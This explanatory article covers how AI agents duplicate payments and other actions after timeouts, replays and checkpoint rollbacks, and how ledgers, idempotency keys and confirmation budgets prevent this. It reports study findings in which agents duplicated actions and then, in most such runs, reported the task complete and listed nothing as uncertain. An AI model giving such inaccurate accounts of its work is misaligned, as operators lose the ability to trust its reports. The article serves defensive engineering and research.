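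Developers can add the missing protection themselves. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a server that needs to remember something between calls create an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. A gateway could use such an identifier for a pending confirmation. The model could read and repeat the identifier, but it would work only for the action in the ledger and only after the manager had signed. The protocol no longer needs shared storage to send a request to any copy of a server, but gateways still need shared storage to recognize a nonce that another copy of the gateway has accepted.

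## Why do single-use tokens fail when the agent asks again?

The gateway in the six-step design shows the manager every proposal, so a second payment needs a second confirmation. In other designs, the manager confirms once, and a separate program, the issuer, gives the agent a single-use token each time it requests one.

Suppose the manager confirms the $500 invoice and the issuer creates token z₁. The agent's software presents z₁, the bank pays, and the reply gets lost. The agent requests authorization again. The confirmation is genuine and covers exactly this payment, so the issuer creates a new token, z₂. Nobody has used z₂ before, so it passes the check and the supplier receives a total of $1,000. This is the semantic replay that Xu and colleagues describe. The issuer's mistake was creating z₂, and a stricter check for used tokens would not have prevented the second payment, because each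 token was used only once.

In a banking example from *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. Before issuing it, the software checks seven conditions, including whether the payee's name comes from a trusted source, but not whether an earlier token has already paid the same invoice. An agent that asks again could therefore get another token and pay the invoice twice. Suresh and Gao built the system to resist prompt injection, which is a different problem.

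### Counting uses of the confirmation

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to count how often the agent has used the confirmation, whatever tokens it used. This requires a definition of "the same action" that doesn't depend on a token. They call it the action identity:

**σ = (P_u, h_c, h_a, R)**

P_u is the user (the manager in the invoice example), h_c identifies the operation (a payment), h_a covers its complete arguments (the payee, $500 and invoice 1042), and R is the resource it affects (the company's bank account).

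The manager's confirmation, e_u, applies to one displayed action and has a budget b, the number of times the action may happen. Together they form the authorization:

**α = (σ, e_u, b)**

α does not include the agent that carries out the action, its session or the policy version. The system stores these separately, as limits on who may use the authorization and when. A second agent that takes over the task therefore works under the same authorization and does not get a new one.

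Three numbers must then stay within the budget:

- **N_issue ≤ b**: the uses that the issuer makes available.
- **N_admit ≤ b**: the uses that the system lets through to the tool.
- **N_effect ≤ b**: the times the action actually happens.

If the budget is one, creating an independent z₂ breaks the first limit. If two programs present z₁ at the same time and both pass the check, they break the second. If the system allows one payment but the bank carries it out twice, that breaks only the third.

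### Issued, Prepared and Committed

CapLease, Xu and colleagues' system for enforcing these limits, starts work after some other check has decided that the action is allowed. Its ledger holds at most one record for each pair of action and confirmation. When the agent asks again, it gets the existing record back. Each permitted use moves through three states:

| Time | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
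| 10:00 | The manager confirms and the issuer creates a record | Issued |
| 10:01 | The agent's software claims the use, and the ledger assigns an idempotency key | Prepared |
| 10:01 | The bank pays, but its reply gets lost | Prepared |
| 10:02 | The agent asks for authorization again and gets the same record | Prepared |
| 10:03 | The software resends the payment with the same key, and the bank returns the original receipt | Committed |

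The move from Issued to Prepared is atomic, so if several programs try to claim the same use, only one succeeds. The ledger computes the key as

**k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)**

where H is a hash function, ν is the record's permanent identifier and j is the number of the use. None of these changes after a crash, so a retry of the same use always has the same key.

The rule of one record per confirmation works only if the system can recognise a confirmation it has already received. If the manager's phone sends one answer twice and the system labels the copies as separate confirmations, that single decision authorises two transfers.

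The manager can withdraw permission while the use is Issued. Once it is Prepared, the request may already have been sent, and CapLease's recovery process continues with the existing key. Suppose the software prepares the payment at 10:01 and crashes before sending it, and the manager cancels at 10:05. When the software restarts, it can still make the payment. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) applies a stricter rule, under which resending a request requires permission that is still valid, but looking up the first attempt is allowed even after a withdrawal. Marla and Bhatnagar note that a system that openly permits resending a prepared request does not violate its own stated guarantee. For payments, though, the stricter rule is closer to what a manager would expect when cancelling.

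An agent can also pass the task to another agent. CapLease then reserves part of the first agent's budget for the second, so they can't both pay. AGENTCAP requires a delegated budget to be no larger than the original, but that rule alone would let each agent make one payment.

### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions. They gave each agent one of four uncertain outcomes and ran each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8%.

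| What happened to the first call | Runs with an equivalent repeat |
|---|---|
| The acknowledgement got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24% |

The rate for each model family was between 36% and 44%, so the behaviour was not limited to one family. But every run included an uncertain outcome, so agents in ordinary use should repeat themselves far less often than 39.8% of the time. A repeat is also not always a mistake, since a payment that never reached the bank needs another attempt. The experiment shows that a system can't rely on the agent to avoid repeats. An issuer that tracked only used tokens created a new token for each of the 4,036 repeats.

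The researchers then compared several defences in 282 scripted workflows. Progent restricts which tools an agent may use, PACT checks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks permission just before an action. The table shows how often each failure got through.

| Defence | Arguments changed after approval | New token for a used confirmation | Same token accepted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
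| Progent | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with a permission check | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures of 100% mean that a defence has no record of earlier uses, not that real systems using it always pay twice. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard check whether an action is allowed, so they allow a repeated payment to the right supplier for the same reason they allowed the first.

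*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol designed to keep passwords and access keys away from agents. The user's device signs a grant that covers the exact operation and a single-use random value. A separate program, called the custodian, checks the grant and performs the operation. In Xu and colleagues' test, the custodian rejected every reused grant, but the agent could always obtain a new one under the same confirmation.

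In SUDP's design, every new grant needs a new signature from whoever authorizes the operation. If that person is the manager, the agent cannot get a second grant unless the manager signs again. Yu and colleagues also allow a program to authorize operations, and a program that signs whenever it finds a valid confirmation would produce the failure in the test. A manager who doesn't know that the first payment went through could also sign for a second, and the custodian would not catch the duplicate because it doesn't compare new grants with earlier ones.

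### Why an ordinary ledger did equally well

CapLease gives the agent's software a manifest, a signed copy of the ledger record that lists the action, the budget and the expiry time. Xu and colleagues also built a version without manifests, called Server Ledger, in which the software receives only a reference to the record and the server looks up its contents. Both versions had the same records, state changes and idempotency keys.

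Neither version failed any of the replay tests, which included stolen authorizations, repeated confirmations and eight programs trying to use one authorization at once. The equal scores are unsurprising, because both versions check the same kind of ledger before every action, but they show that the manifest adds nothing to replay protection. A signature stays valid after the payment, so only a stored record can show that the approval has been used.

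A manifest is still useful when separate programs need to read the limits of an authorization, but a company with a single gateway can do without one. Either way, the company has to protect the ledger, because restoring it from an old backup could make a used authorization look unused. Authorizing and recording an action took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for ordinary use.

The ledger also has to record a reservation for each action before the action starts. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested several versions of an agent system with crashes and repeated requests. A version that stored permissions and kept a log, but did not reserve actions, repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials, as did a version that stored nothing permanently. The full system, with reservations and a tool that recognised repeated keys, had no repeats.

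When the researcher removed the reservations but kept the tool's own check, there were still no repeats in 300 trials. The tool's check can be enough, but in these trials the software assigned a fixed identifier to each action. When an agent composes a new request for the same action, the system has to detect that it duplicates the earlier one.

### Which requests count as the same action?

Xu and colleagues tested this on 27 high-risk tools, using 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool cut the number of equivalent pairs that went unmatched from 45 (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%). The rules never treated two different actions as the same, although a sample of 324 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1%. CapLease rejects a call if it can't tell which action the call describes.

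When an agent rewrites its own work, its repeated calls are harder to match to earlier ones. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that wrote code to operate simulated apps. Some of this code failed after it had already changed something. In a sample of 30 recoveries that caused harm, the agents made 132 harmful changes, many of them duplicates. Comparing the contents of calls would have matched 100 to 118 of the 132 to an earlier call, depending on which fields were compared. One agent repeatedly saved the same address under new names, which only the loosest comparison would have caught.

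The same comparison would also have matched at least 250 changes that the tasks required. For example, after emptying a shopping cart, an agent had to add the same product again. Asking the model to label its operations did not solve the problem either, because in a pilot with 17 cases it often gave a repeated operation a new label.

CapLease avoids some of these false matches because it compares the confirmation as well as the contents. Suppose the company owes a supplier for two $500 deliveries, and its payment tool has no field for the invoice number, so the two payments have the same action identity. If the manager confirms each one separately, the ledger creates two records and both payments go through, but if the manager confirms once with a budget of one, the supplier receives only $500.

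Separate confirmations can also lead to duplicate payments. If the agent loses track of the first payment and its new request opens another confirmation screen, the manager may approve it, and CapLease will treat that approval as permission for another payment. The screen should therefore show that an identical payment went out at 10:01, or that one is still unresolved.

### Budgets above one

A manager who wants to make the same $500 payment three times can confirm it once with a budget of three. The ledger then creates three uses, each with its own key. Xu and colleagues tested budgets of one, two, five and ten in 7,896 cases. They found no violation of the three limits, and legitimate requests could still use the whole budget.

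Such a budget covers only identical actions, because the action identity includes every argument, so it can't limit total spending across payments of different amounts. It also doesn't control when the payments happen. If the three payments are for January, February and March, an agent that loses its record of the January payment could pay again the same afternoon using February's permission. The total would stay within the budget, but the supplier would receive $1,000 in January. Giving each payment its own date and confirmation avoids this.

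Strict single-use permissions can also stop an agent from finishing ordinary work. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) tested a system that tied each permission to exact arguments and one use. Out of 48 ordinary tasks, the number completed fell from 41 to 20 with one model and from 42 to 25 with another. In a later experiment with less exact permissions, allowing three uses instead of one increased completions from 14 to 22 and from 18 to 26. None of the attacks in that experiment succeeded.

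This is weak evidence for larger payment budgets. The permissions also covered harmless calls that an agent may reasonably repeat, such as listing chat channels. Tong and colleagues examined 38 tasks from the first experiment that failed only under the strict system. Of these, 33 involved arguments that did not match the permission, and one involved a permission that had already been used. The later runs also varied at random, so part of the improvement may be chance.

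### Tools with the wrong label

CapLease protects only the calls that someone has classed as consequential. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when that classification is wrong. With correct labels, none of 9,584 security cases led to an unsafe action. When they labeled tools with outside effects as read-only, 9,302 cases (97.1%) did. This shows that once a payment tool has a read-only label, almost nothing else in the design stops a bad call. The 97.1% is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

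Signing the labels prevents an attacker from changing them later, but it cannot correct a label that was wrong from the start. In another test, the system rejected all 27 attempts to downgrade a high-risk tool when the labels were signed, and accepted all 27 when they were not.

Wrong labels occur in practice. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined destructive tools from MCP's official registry. They calculated that if every application asked for approval except for tools labeled read-only or non-destructive, the tool would still run without approval in 5.4% of the pairings between a destructive tool and an application. Including tools that their automatic search had missed raised this to at least 10.6%.

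A missing label is less dangerous, because MCP treats an unlabelled tool as destructive. Under the protocol, applications should also not trust labels unless they trust the server that supplies them. An operator should therefore classify its own payment and deletion tools by hand and treat any unknown tool as consequential.

### Tools without idempotency keys

Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted the system's processes in 12,000 test schedules, covering twelve possible crash points. No action happened twice as long as the tool honoured idempotency keys. Duplicates did appear with a tool that ignored the keys, because the ledger doesn't show whether a request took effect just before a crash.

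MCP's standard labels don't help much here. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that a label can mark a tool as safe to repeat but cannot supply an idempotency key. A tool that accepts keys has to list them among its arguments, so a gateway needs separate instructions for each tool.

Without an idempotency key, the gateway can look for the payment before retrying, but Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this check is not enough if the first request may still be in progress. AID-Guard marks such a payment as uncertain, keeps its permission reserved, and allows no retry or replacement until there is reliable evidence of the outcome.

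Marla and Bhatnagar's experiment shows the drawback of this caution. They ran scripted refunds, without a language model, through 42 combinations of faults and services. Retrying with the same key met their rules in 31 cases. In nine of the other 11, the service issued more refunds than permitted because it did not support keys or had already deleted them. Looking up the first attempt and never resending it met the rules in all 42 cases, but left the outcome unknown in six.

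### What the agent does after a refusal

A refusal protects the budget, but the agent may then abandon the task or keep trying variations of the same call. Xu and colleagues tested agents on 100 tasks that included an attack. The agents safely completed 9 tasks with no structured explanation of a refusal, 37 with one, and 55 when they also used the explanation to make a new plan.

Almost half the tasks therefore remained unfinished even with the most helpful response. When an agent repeats a payment request, the gateway can often avoid refusing it. If the ledger entry is Committed, the gateway can return the saved receipt. If the entry is still Prepared, the gateway should report that the outcome is unknown, so that the agent doesn't announce a successful payment or ask the manager to approve another.

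## When a call times out, what stops the agent from repeating it?

A ledger entry marked Prepared shows that the software may have sent a payment, but not whether the bank made it. If the call times out, the request may never have arrived, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the request may still be queued. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li measured how often agents repeat an action in this situation and compared several ways to prevent it.

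### What LIMBO tests

Li's test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agent gets an ordinary office task, such as charging three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team. LIMBO then disrupts one call with one of twelve faults. Some faults are clear refusals, while others leave the outcome unknown. The agent can look up past actions, wait, or ask a simulated operator who knows what happened.

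Li tested nine models from five companies in a simple agent loop, and some of them in three production agent programs (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI), across 25,930 runs in total. Ordinary code graded each run against a record of every effect, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it later. The choice of program made little difference, with duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs in the three production programs and 26% in the simple loop.

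The table shows how often the models duplicated an action in the simple loop. Li counts six of the nine as frontier (most capable) models. The table leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect but the server reported an error | 8% | 47% |
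| The action took effect after the timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models do well after a lost reply because they nearly always look up the first attempt before trying again. This habit doesn't help when a call is delivered twice, because the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check. Nearly every model had the same rate for double delivery, so the 74% mainly reflects how many of the test's actions were unsafe to run twice.

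These rates may understate duplication in everyday use, because every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, the duplicate rate after late commits rose from 58% to 71%.

The agents' own reports would usually not have alerted anyone to the duplicate actions. In 90% of the main experiment's 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain.

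### A payment that arrives late

A late commit is a request that times out and takes effect afterwards. Suppose the bank accepts no idempotency keys and the $500 payment gets stuck in a queue for 90 seconds, the delay Li used in most of the tests:

| Time | What the agent does | What happens at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | Sends the payment | The request waits in a queue |
| 10:02:30 | Gets a timeout | The request is still waiting |
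| 10:02:40 | Looks up recent payments and finds none | The request is still waiting |
| 10:02:50 | Sends the payment again and gets a receipt | The bank pays $500 |
| 10:03:30 | Reports that it has paid the invoice | The first request goes through and the bank pays another $500 |

The lookup at 10:02:40 was accurate, but it could not show a payment that had not happened yet. In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake with a LinkedIn post. After a timeout, it checked the latest posts, found nothing and posted again, and then the first post appeared too.

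Li proves that better checking can't solve this problem. Consider two cases that both begin with a timeout. In one, the request is gone for good. In the other, it takes effect after a delay δ. Lookups may also lag behind by a time λ, so a new payment takes that long to appear in them. Suppose a policy bases its decisions only on what it observes, and always completes the task within a time T when the request is gone. Then:

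**If δ > T + λ, the policy causes a duplicate in the second case.**

If the request is lost, the only way to complete the task is to resend it, so the policy must do so by time T. If the request is only late, every lookup up to that moment gives the same result as if it were lost. The policy therefore resends it in this case too, and the original takes effect later.

The argument applies to any model, however capable, because the missing information isn't available yet. An agent can avoid the duplicate by not resending the request, but if the first request was lost, the payment never happens. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest late-commit rate, at 25%, and in one run it asked the operator instead of posting again.

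If the service guarantees that no request stays in progress longer than some limit Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ after the timeout and look again. An empty result is then conclusive. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

All 123 agents that decided on their own to wait at least a minute before resending caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them waited for the length of the lookup's published lag, counting from the error message, but the lag starts only when the delayed action takes effect.

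### Why one key is enough

Li's second proof shows that if an agent keeps resending a request with the same idempotency key until it gets a reply, the action will happen exactly once. The proof assumes that the service acts on each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

The delayed original, the retry and any copy the network makes all have the same key, so at most one of them takes effect. Since the agent keeps trying until it gets a reply, at least one does. In the timeline above, the bank would pay at 10:02:50 and ignore the original when it arrived at 10:03:30.

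To measure the difference this makes, Li changed the simulated services so that all eleven actions that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key, up from two. Nothing else changed, and the four models in this experiment received no instruction to use keys beyond the tools' descriptions. They attached a key in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for double delivery.

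The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Li examined 490 retries after late commits where keys were available:

| Key on the retry | Retries | Share that caused a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Same key as the first attempt | 432 | 0% |
| First attempt had no key | 56 | 68% |
| Different key from the first attempt | 2 | 100% |

If the first request had no idempotency key, adding one to the retry doesn't help, because the service cannot match the two requests. Changing the key between attempts causes the same problem. In one case, the agent added "-retry1" to the end of the original key.

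### When the service forgets or loses the key

The second proof also depends on the service still having the key when the retry arrives. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, studied this problem in payment programs that save their progress at intervals and repeat recent work after a crash. The longest possible gap between the first attempt and the repeat is roughly

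**H = time since last save + time offline + restart delay + time to clear the backlog + lateness of incoming records**

If the service forgets keys sooner than H, the program can charge a customer twice even though it uses the same key both times.

In Sharma's example, a program saves every 60 seconds and the longest expected outage is 45 minutes. H comes to about an hour and a half, because clearing the backlog can take as long as the outage. Stripe's minimum of 24 hours is well above that, but Chargebee's 30 minutes is too short.

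Sharma confirmed the effect by killing a real program just after it made a charge, then restarting it after a simulated payment service had discarded the key. The service charged again. When the service kept the key for longer, the same crash and retry produced only one charge.

Short tests miss most cases of this fault. A simulated five-minute outage revealed 15% of the faulty configurations that Sharma generated, and finding all of them took a simulated outage of 12 hours.

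A service can also lose a key through a bug in its own code. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that records decisions about agents' tool calls. The service first saves the record, then marks the key as used in a separate step. If the database saves the record but its confirmation gets lost, the service reports an error and releases the key. A retry with the same key then creates a second record.

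The researchers found this problem by reading the code. They did not see it happen in a test, although the fault that triggers it did occur once. Saving the key and the record in a single database transaction fixes the problem, because either both are saved or neither is.

### Is waiting as good as a key?

Li also tested software that holds back a retry for a set time and then looks up the first attempt. In one version, every late request took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without a duplicate.

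| Method | Success with a 90-second delay | Success with a variable delay | Average time per task with a variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys available, and software attaches them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

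When the delay was short and known, waiting two minutes worked better than idempotency keys, because agents sometimes left keys out or changed them. But with variable delays, even an hour's wait was less reliable than keys and took far longer. The percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will fail if a request can take longer than the wait.

A company can use both methods, depending on the bank. If the bank accepts idempotency keys, the gateway can retry immediately with the original key. If it doesn't, but guarantees to finish or drop every request within two minutes, the gateway can wait that long and then check whether the request went through.

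### Who should create the key?

The model is a poor choice for preventing a repeated call. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a timed-out call, its original key, and a clear explanation that no other key would prevent a duplicate. Some prompts also included a line with a second, useless key.

Two of the models, Sol and Terra, used the right key in all 40 attempts whatever the extra line said. The third, Luna, also did so when there was no extra line. But when the prompt described the useless key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in 10 of 40 attempts, used the wrong one in 11, and left the task unresolved in 19. With the label "Alternative key string", it used the right key 39 times.

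The experiment showed that a few words in a prompt can change which key a model picks. An old key in a log or an example could have the same effect. The experiment covered four simulated software tasks, with the models' extended reasoning switched off, so it does not measure how often agents confuse keys in ordinary use.

Li suggests that the program around the model assign one key to each intended action and use that key in place of any the model supplies on a retry. The gateway described earlier already stores one key in each confirmation's ledger entry, so it only has to ignore any key in the model's tool call.

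The key also has to survive a restart. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* explains how to do this in programs that resume by rerunning their code and skipping recorded steps. If the program generates a random key inside a recorded step, it gets the same key back after a restart. A random key generated outside such a step changes with each restart, so the payment can go through twice.

There are two common ways to make a key. One is to generate a random identifier, as Jena and Dalal's draft standard recommends. The draft expired in April 2026, but a new version released in October, with Dmitrii Tishkin as a third author, keeps that recommendation. A random key reliably identifies one action only if the software saves it before sending anything. Stripe also suggests the second way, which is to derive the key from an existing object, such as a shopping cart's ID.

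For the supplier's payment, the company could derive the key from its own account number and the invoice number, 1042. Software that has lost its records could then derive the same key again. But if the company pays the invoice in two instalments of $250, both payments would have the same key, so the key must also include an instalment number.

The key has to be in place before any automatic retries begin, no matter who creates it. Many software libraries resend a request after a timeout without notifying the model. When Li added such retries without keys, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. An operator should turn these retries off for payments unless they reuse the original key.

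### A key that depends on the clock

Some designs calculate the key from the request itself, so that nobody has to save it. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana propose this formula:

**k = hash(agent, action type, contents, time bucket)**

The time bucket, a fixed slot on the clock, can make the bank pay twice, because a retry in the next bucket gets a new key. It can also make the bank skip an intended payment, because two payments with the same contents in one bucket share a key.

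The paper does not specify the bucket's length, and changing it reduces one error but increases the other. If the first request comes at a random moment in a bucket of length B, a retry after time d, where d is less than B, gets a new key with probability d/B. Two intended payments separated by time g, also less than B, get the same key with probability 1 − g/B.

| Bucket length | Chance that a retry after 30 seconds gets a new key | Chance that two intended payments 5 minutes apart get the same key |
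|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 5% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 92% |
| 1 day | 0.03% | 99.7% |

The design avoids the first error as long as the retry happens inside the software that wraps the tool, because that software calculates the key once and reuses it. The risk arises when the agent itself repeats the call or restarts. When the wrapper runs out of attempts, it reports a failure even if the outcome is unknown, so the model may reasonably try again. The formula also includes the agent's identity, so a second agent that takes over the task gets a different key.

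Mansoor and colleagues tested their design on two tasks with one model, in 300 runs. At the highest fault rate, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The wrapper also looks up the first attempt before retrying. The researchers did not test the keys separately or try a retry across a bucket boundary, so the results provide little evidence about the formula. They also compared the wrapper with an agent they had told to retry without checking. When Li added a similar check to four newer models, the weakest completed 62% of tasks without a duplicate, up from 59%, and the other three did not improve.

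AWS documents a tool that also hashes a request's contents and treats identical requests within a set time window as duplicates. If the window starts with the first request instead of at a fixed clock time, a quick retry can't fall into a new window. But the tool can still treat two identical payments as one when both were intended.

Malcolm Featonby, an engineer at Amazon, discusses the same problem for rented servers in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*. A customer who sends two identical requests may want two identical servers, so Amazon prefers a customer-supplied identifier. For payments, including the invoice and instalment numbers in the key keeps intended payments separate and removes the need for a time bucket.

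### When a service accepts no keys

Without idempotency keys, a gateway needs other evidence that a retry is safe. Liu and colleagues require that evidence to show that the first attempt has ended, had no effect, and cannot take effect later. An empty search result shows none of this if the request could still be in a queue.

Some services let the sender check the status of a particular request. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed set of protocols for agents on the internet, requires this after a timeout if the request may already have had an effect. The sender checks using the original request's identifier instead of submitting again. This works if the service can distinguish a request that has failed for good from one that is still in progress. A "not found" reply is weaker evidence of failure, because the request may not have arrived yet.

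A conditional write is an instruction that takes effect only if some condition still holds. If the company owns the database, it can allow only one row for each invoice number. Then only the first request to arrive adds invoice 1042, even if that request is the retry. But suppose a request closes a support ticket only if the ticket is open. If it arrives late, after a colleague has reopened the ticket, it will close the ticket again. Checking a version number that increases with every change prevents this. However, a condition in the company's own database can't stop an outside bank from paying twice.

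Another option is to try only once. AWS's software can store a record that a step is about to start, and run the step only after the record is safely saved. If the program crashes, the software reports an interruption and does not run the step again, as long as the operator has also turned off retries. AWS describes this combination as a guarantee that the step runs exactly once, but it guarantees at most once, because a crash after the record is saved and before the payment is made would leave the supplier unpaid.

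The remaining option is to ask a person, which agents in LIMBO did most readily when a service had no way to look up past actions. In that case, frontier models asked the operator in 87% of runs and duplicated the action in 13%. When a lookup was available, they used it instead of asking and duplicated the action in 28% to 31% of runs. The lookup gave them false confidence because it couldn't show a delayed request.

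Safety software can have the same effect. Li tested a gateway that sent the model a notice that it would check before allowing any identical retry. With this notice, after late commits, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. A gateway's notice should therefore state that the outcome is unknown, without adding that the gateway will check.

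*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what the person needs to know: the requests involved, their known effects, what remains uncertain, the work still to do, the permitted next steps, and the time and money already spent. For the unpaid invoice, the message might say that the agent sent one $500 request at 10:02, that the bank's records showed no payment at 10:04, and that the request could still go through. It should also warn the manager not to pay by another route yet.

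The agent can often do other work while the outcome of the timed-out call is unresolved. Zhu and colleagues tested two small models on 29 simulated cases each, with a program blocking unsafe retries throughout. When a second program recommended the next step, such as waiting, checking or moving on to an unrelated task, the models safely completed 30 of the 58 attempts, compared with 9 when they received only the evidence. The second program had a list of every possible delay and outcome, which a real company would seldom have.

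LIMBO's operator also had the advantage of always knowing what had happened. But a bank employee who looks at 10:04 may see the same empty list as the agent, so the manager needs to ask whether the bank can cancel the original request, or when it will expire.

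## What happens when an agent is restored to an earlier state?

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that they can load after a crash or a mistake. Loading a checkpoint, called a rollback, restores the agent's earlier state but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. In the earlier invoice example, the rollback restored the manager's confirmation but didn't reverse the $500 payment. A restored agent may also have no record of trying to pay, whereas after a timeout its context still shows the attempt.

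Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a user undo a chosen request and everything after it. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the undone steps stay in the log, but ADK leaves them out of the model's context. Developers have to repair any changes to outside systems themselves. After a rewind, the operator's log may therefore show a payment that is missing from the agent's context.

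### Three kinds of checkpoint

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems and sorted their checkpoints by what they restore. (A framework is the software library that runs the agent loop.)

| Kind | What it restores | What it leaves out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The conversation, finished steps and pending steps | Files and running programs | LangGraph, CrewAI |
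| Workspace | Project files, sometimes with part or all of the conversation | Running programs and files outside the project | Hermes, Cline |
| Whole machine | All files and the memory of running programs | Anything on other machines | E2B |

None of these checkpoints includes the bank's records. A whole-machine checkpoint can also be used to start several copies of the agent, each with the manager's confirmation in its context.

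A restored agent may repeat actions it took before it stopped. LangGraph, for example, divides a job into blocks of code called nodes, and LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that an interrupted job resumes at the start of the node where it stopped. If that node had already paid a supplier, it pays again. Developers can prevent this by putting the payment in a "task", whose saved result LangGraph is supposed to reuse.

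*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found that LangGraph 1.2.9 reused a task's saved result after a pause for approval but ran the task again after a crash.

### A new reference number for the same payment

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a restored agent does about a payment it has already made. They ran the agent program Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. They restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer.

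After the restore, the agent requested the same transfer with a new reference number, so the bank treated it as a separate payment. This happened in all 10 restored runs and in none of the 10 runs without a restore.

The test covered one model, one agent program and one simulated bank. Even for that combination, a result of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 70%. Trofimov and Novikov cite another experiment, Rubicon, in which agents created new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. The problem has therefore appeared in more than one test, but at different rates.

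Zheng and colleagues explain that duplicate checks rely on a retry being identical to the original request. A language model's retry may differ because its output can vary even at the most predictable setting. A more predictable model would not solve the problem if the reference number is randomly generated after the checkpoint, because the restored agent would get a new number. The software has to store the original number where the rollback can't erase it.

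### A spent approval that comes back

A rollback can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and uses it to delete the data. If someone then restores the agent to a point after it received the token but before it used it, the token is back in its context with no sign that the agent has used it.

In Zheng and colleagues' test, a server that checked only the signature accepted the token again in both attempts. A server that kept a record of used tokens refused it. Two attempts are very few, but a signature check alone can't detect reuse, because using a token doesn't change its signature.

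In the paper's example, the second use of the token deletes a different customer's data. Tying the token to one customer would prevent this, but a server that checks only the signature would still let the original deletion run twice.

One approval can also restart several copies of a job. Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph job at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, the approved action ran once for each process. Before any of the job's code runs, Khan's fix records in shared storage that the approval has been used. With this fix, only one process could continue.

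### Execution continuity

Rollback has received little attention in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. Wu and colleagues offer a general test, which they call execution continuity, of whether a restored agent is safe to continue. The states, decisions and outside effects it relies on must fit together as they would in one uninterrupted run.

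They identified five ways to break it and looked for each one in 1,735 runs, covering 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent remembers checking a file, but the file is not in the checkpoint and comes back in an unchecked version | 67.2% |
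| Saved parts come from different moments | The record of a passed test is newer than the restored code | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
| A repeated step has a different result | A random test misses a fault that it found the first time | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint has no record of an outside effect | The agent has paid, but its restored state shows an unpaid invoice | 2.3% |

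Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch that could change the task's outcome as a failure, so these percentages do not measure how often rollback causes harm. The last row matters most for payments, but few of the benchmark tasks changed anything on an outside service. A payment agent would have far more opportunities for this failure.

E2B had neither of the first two failures, because it saves files and memory together, but it had all of the other three. A larger checkpoint makes the agent's state more consistent but doesn't make it match the bank's.

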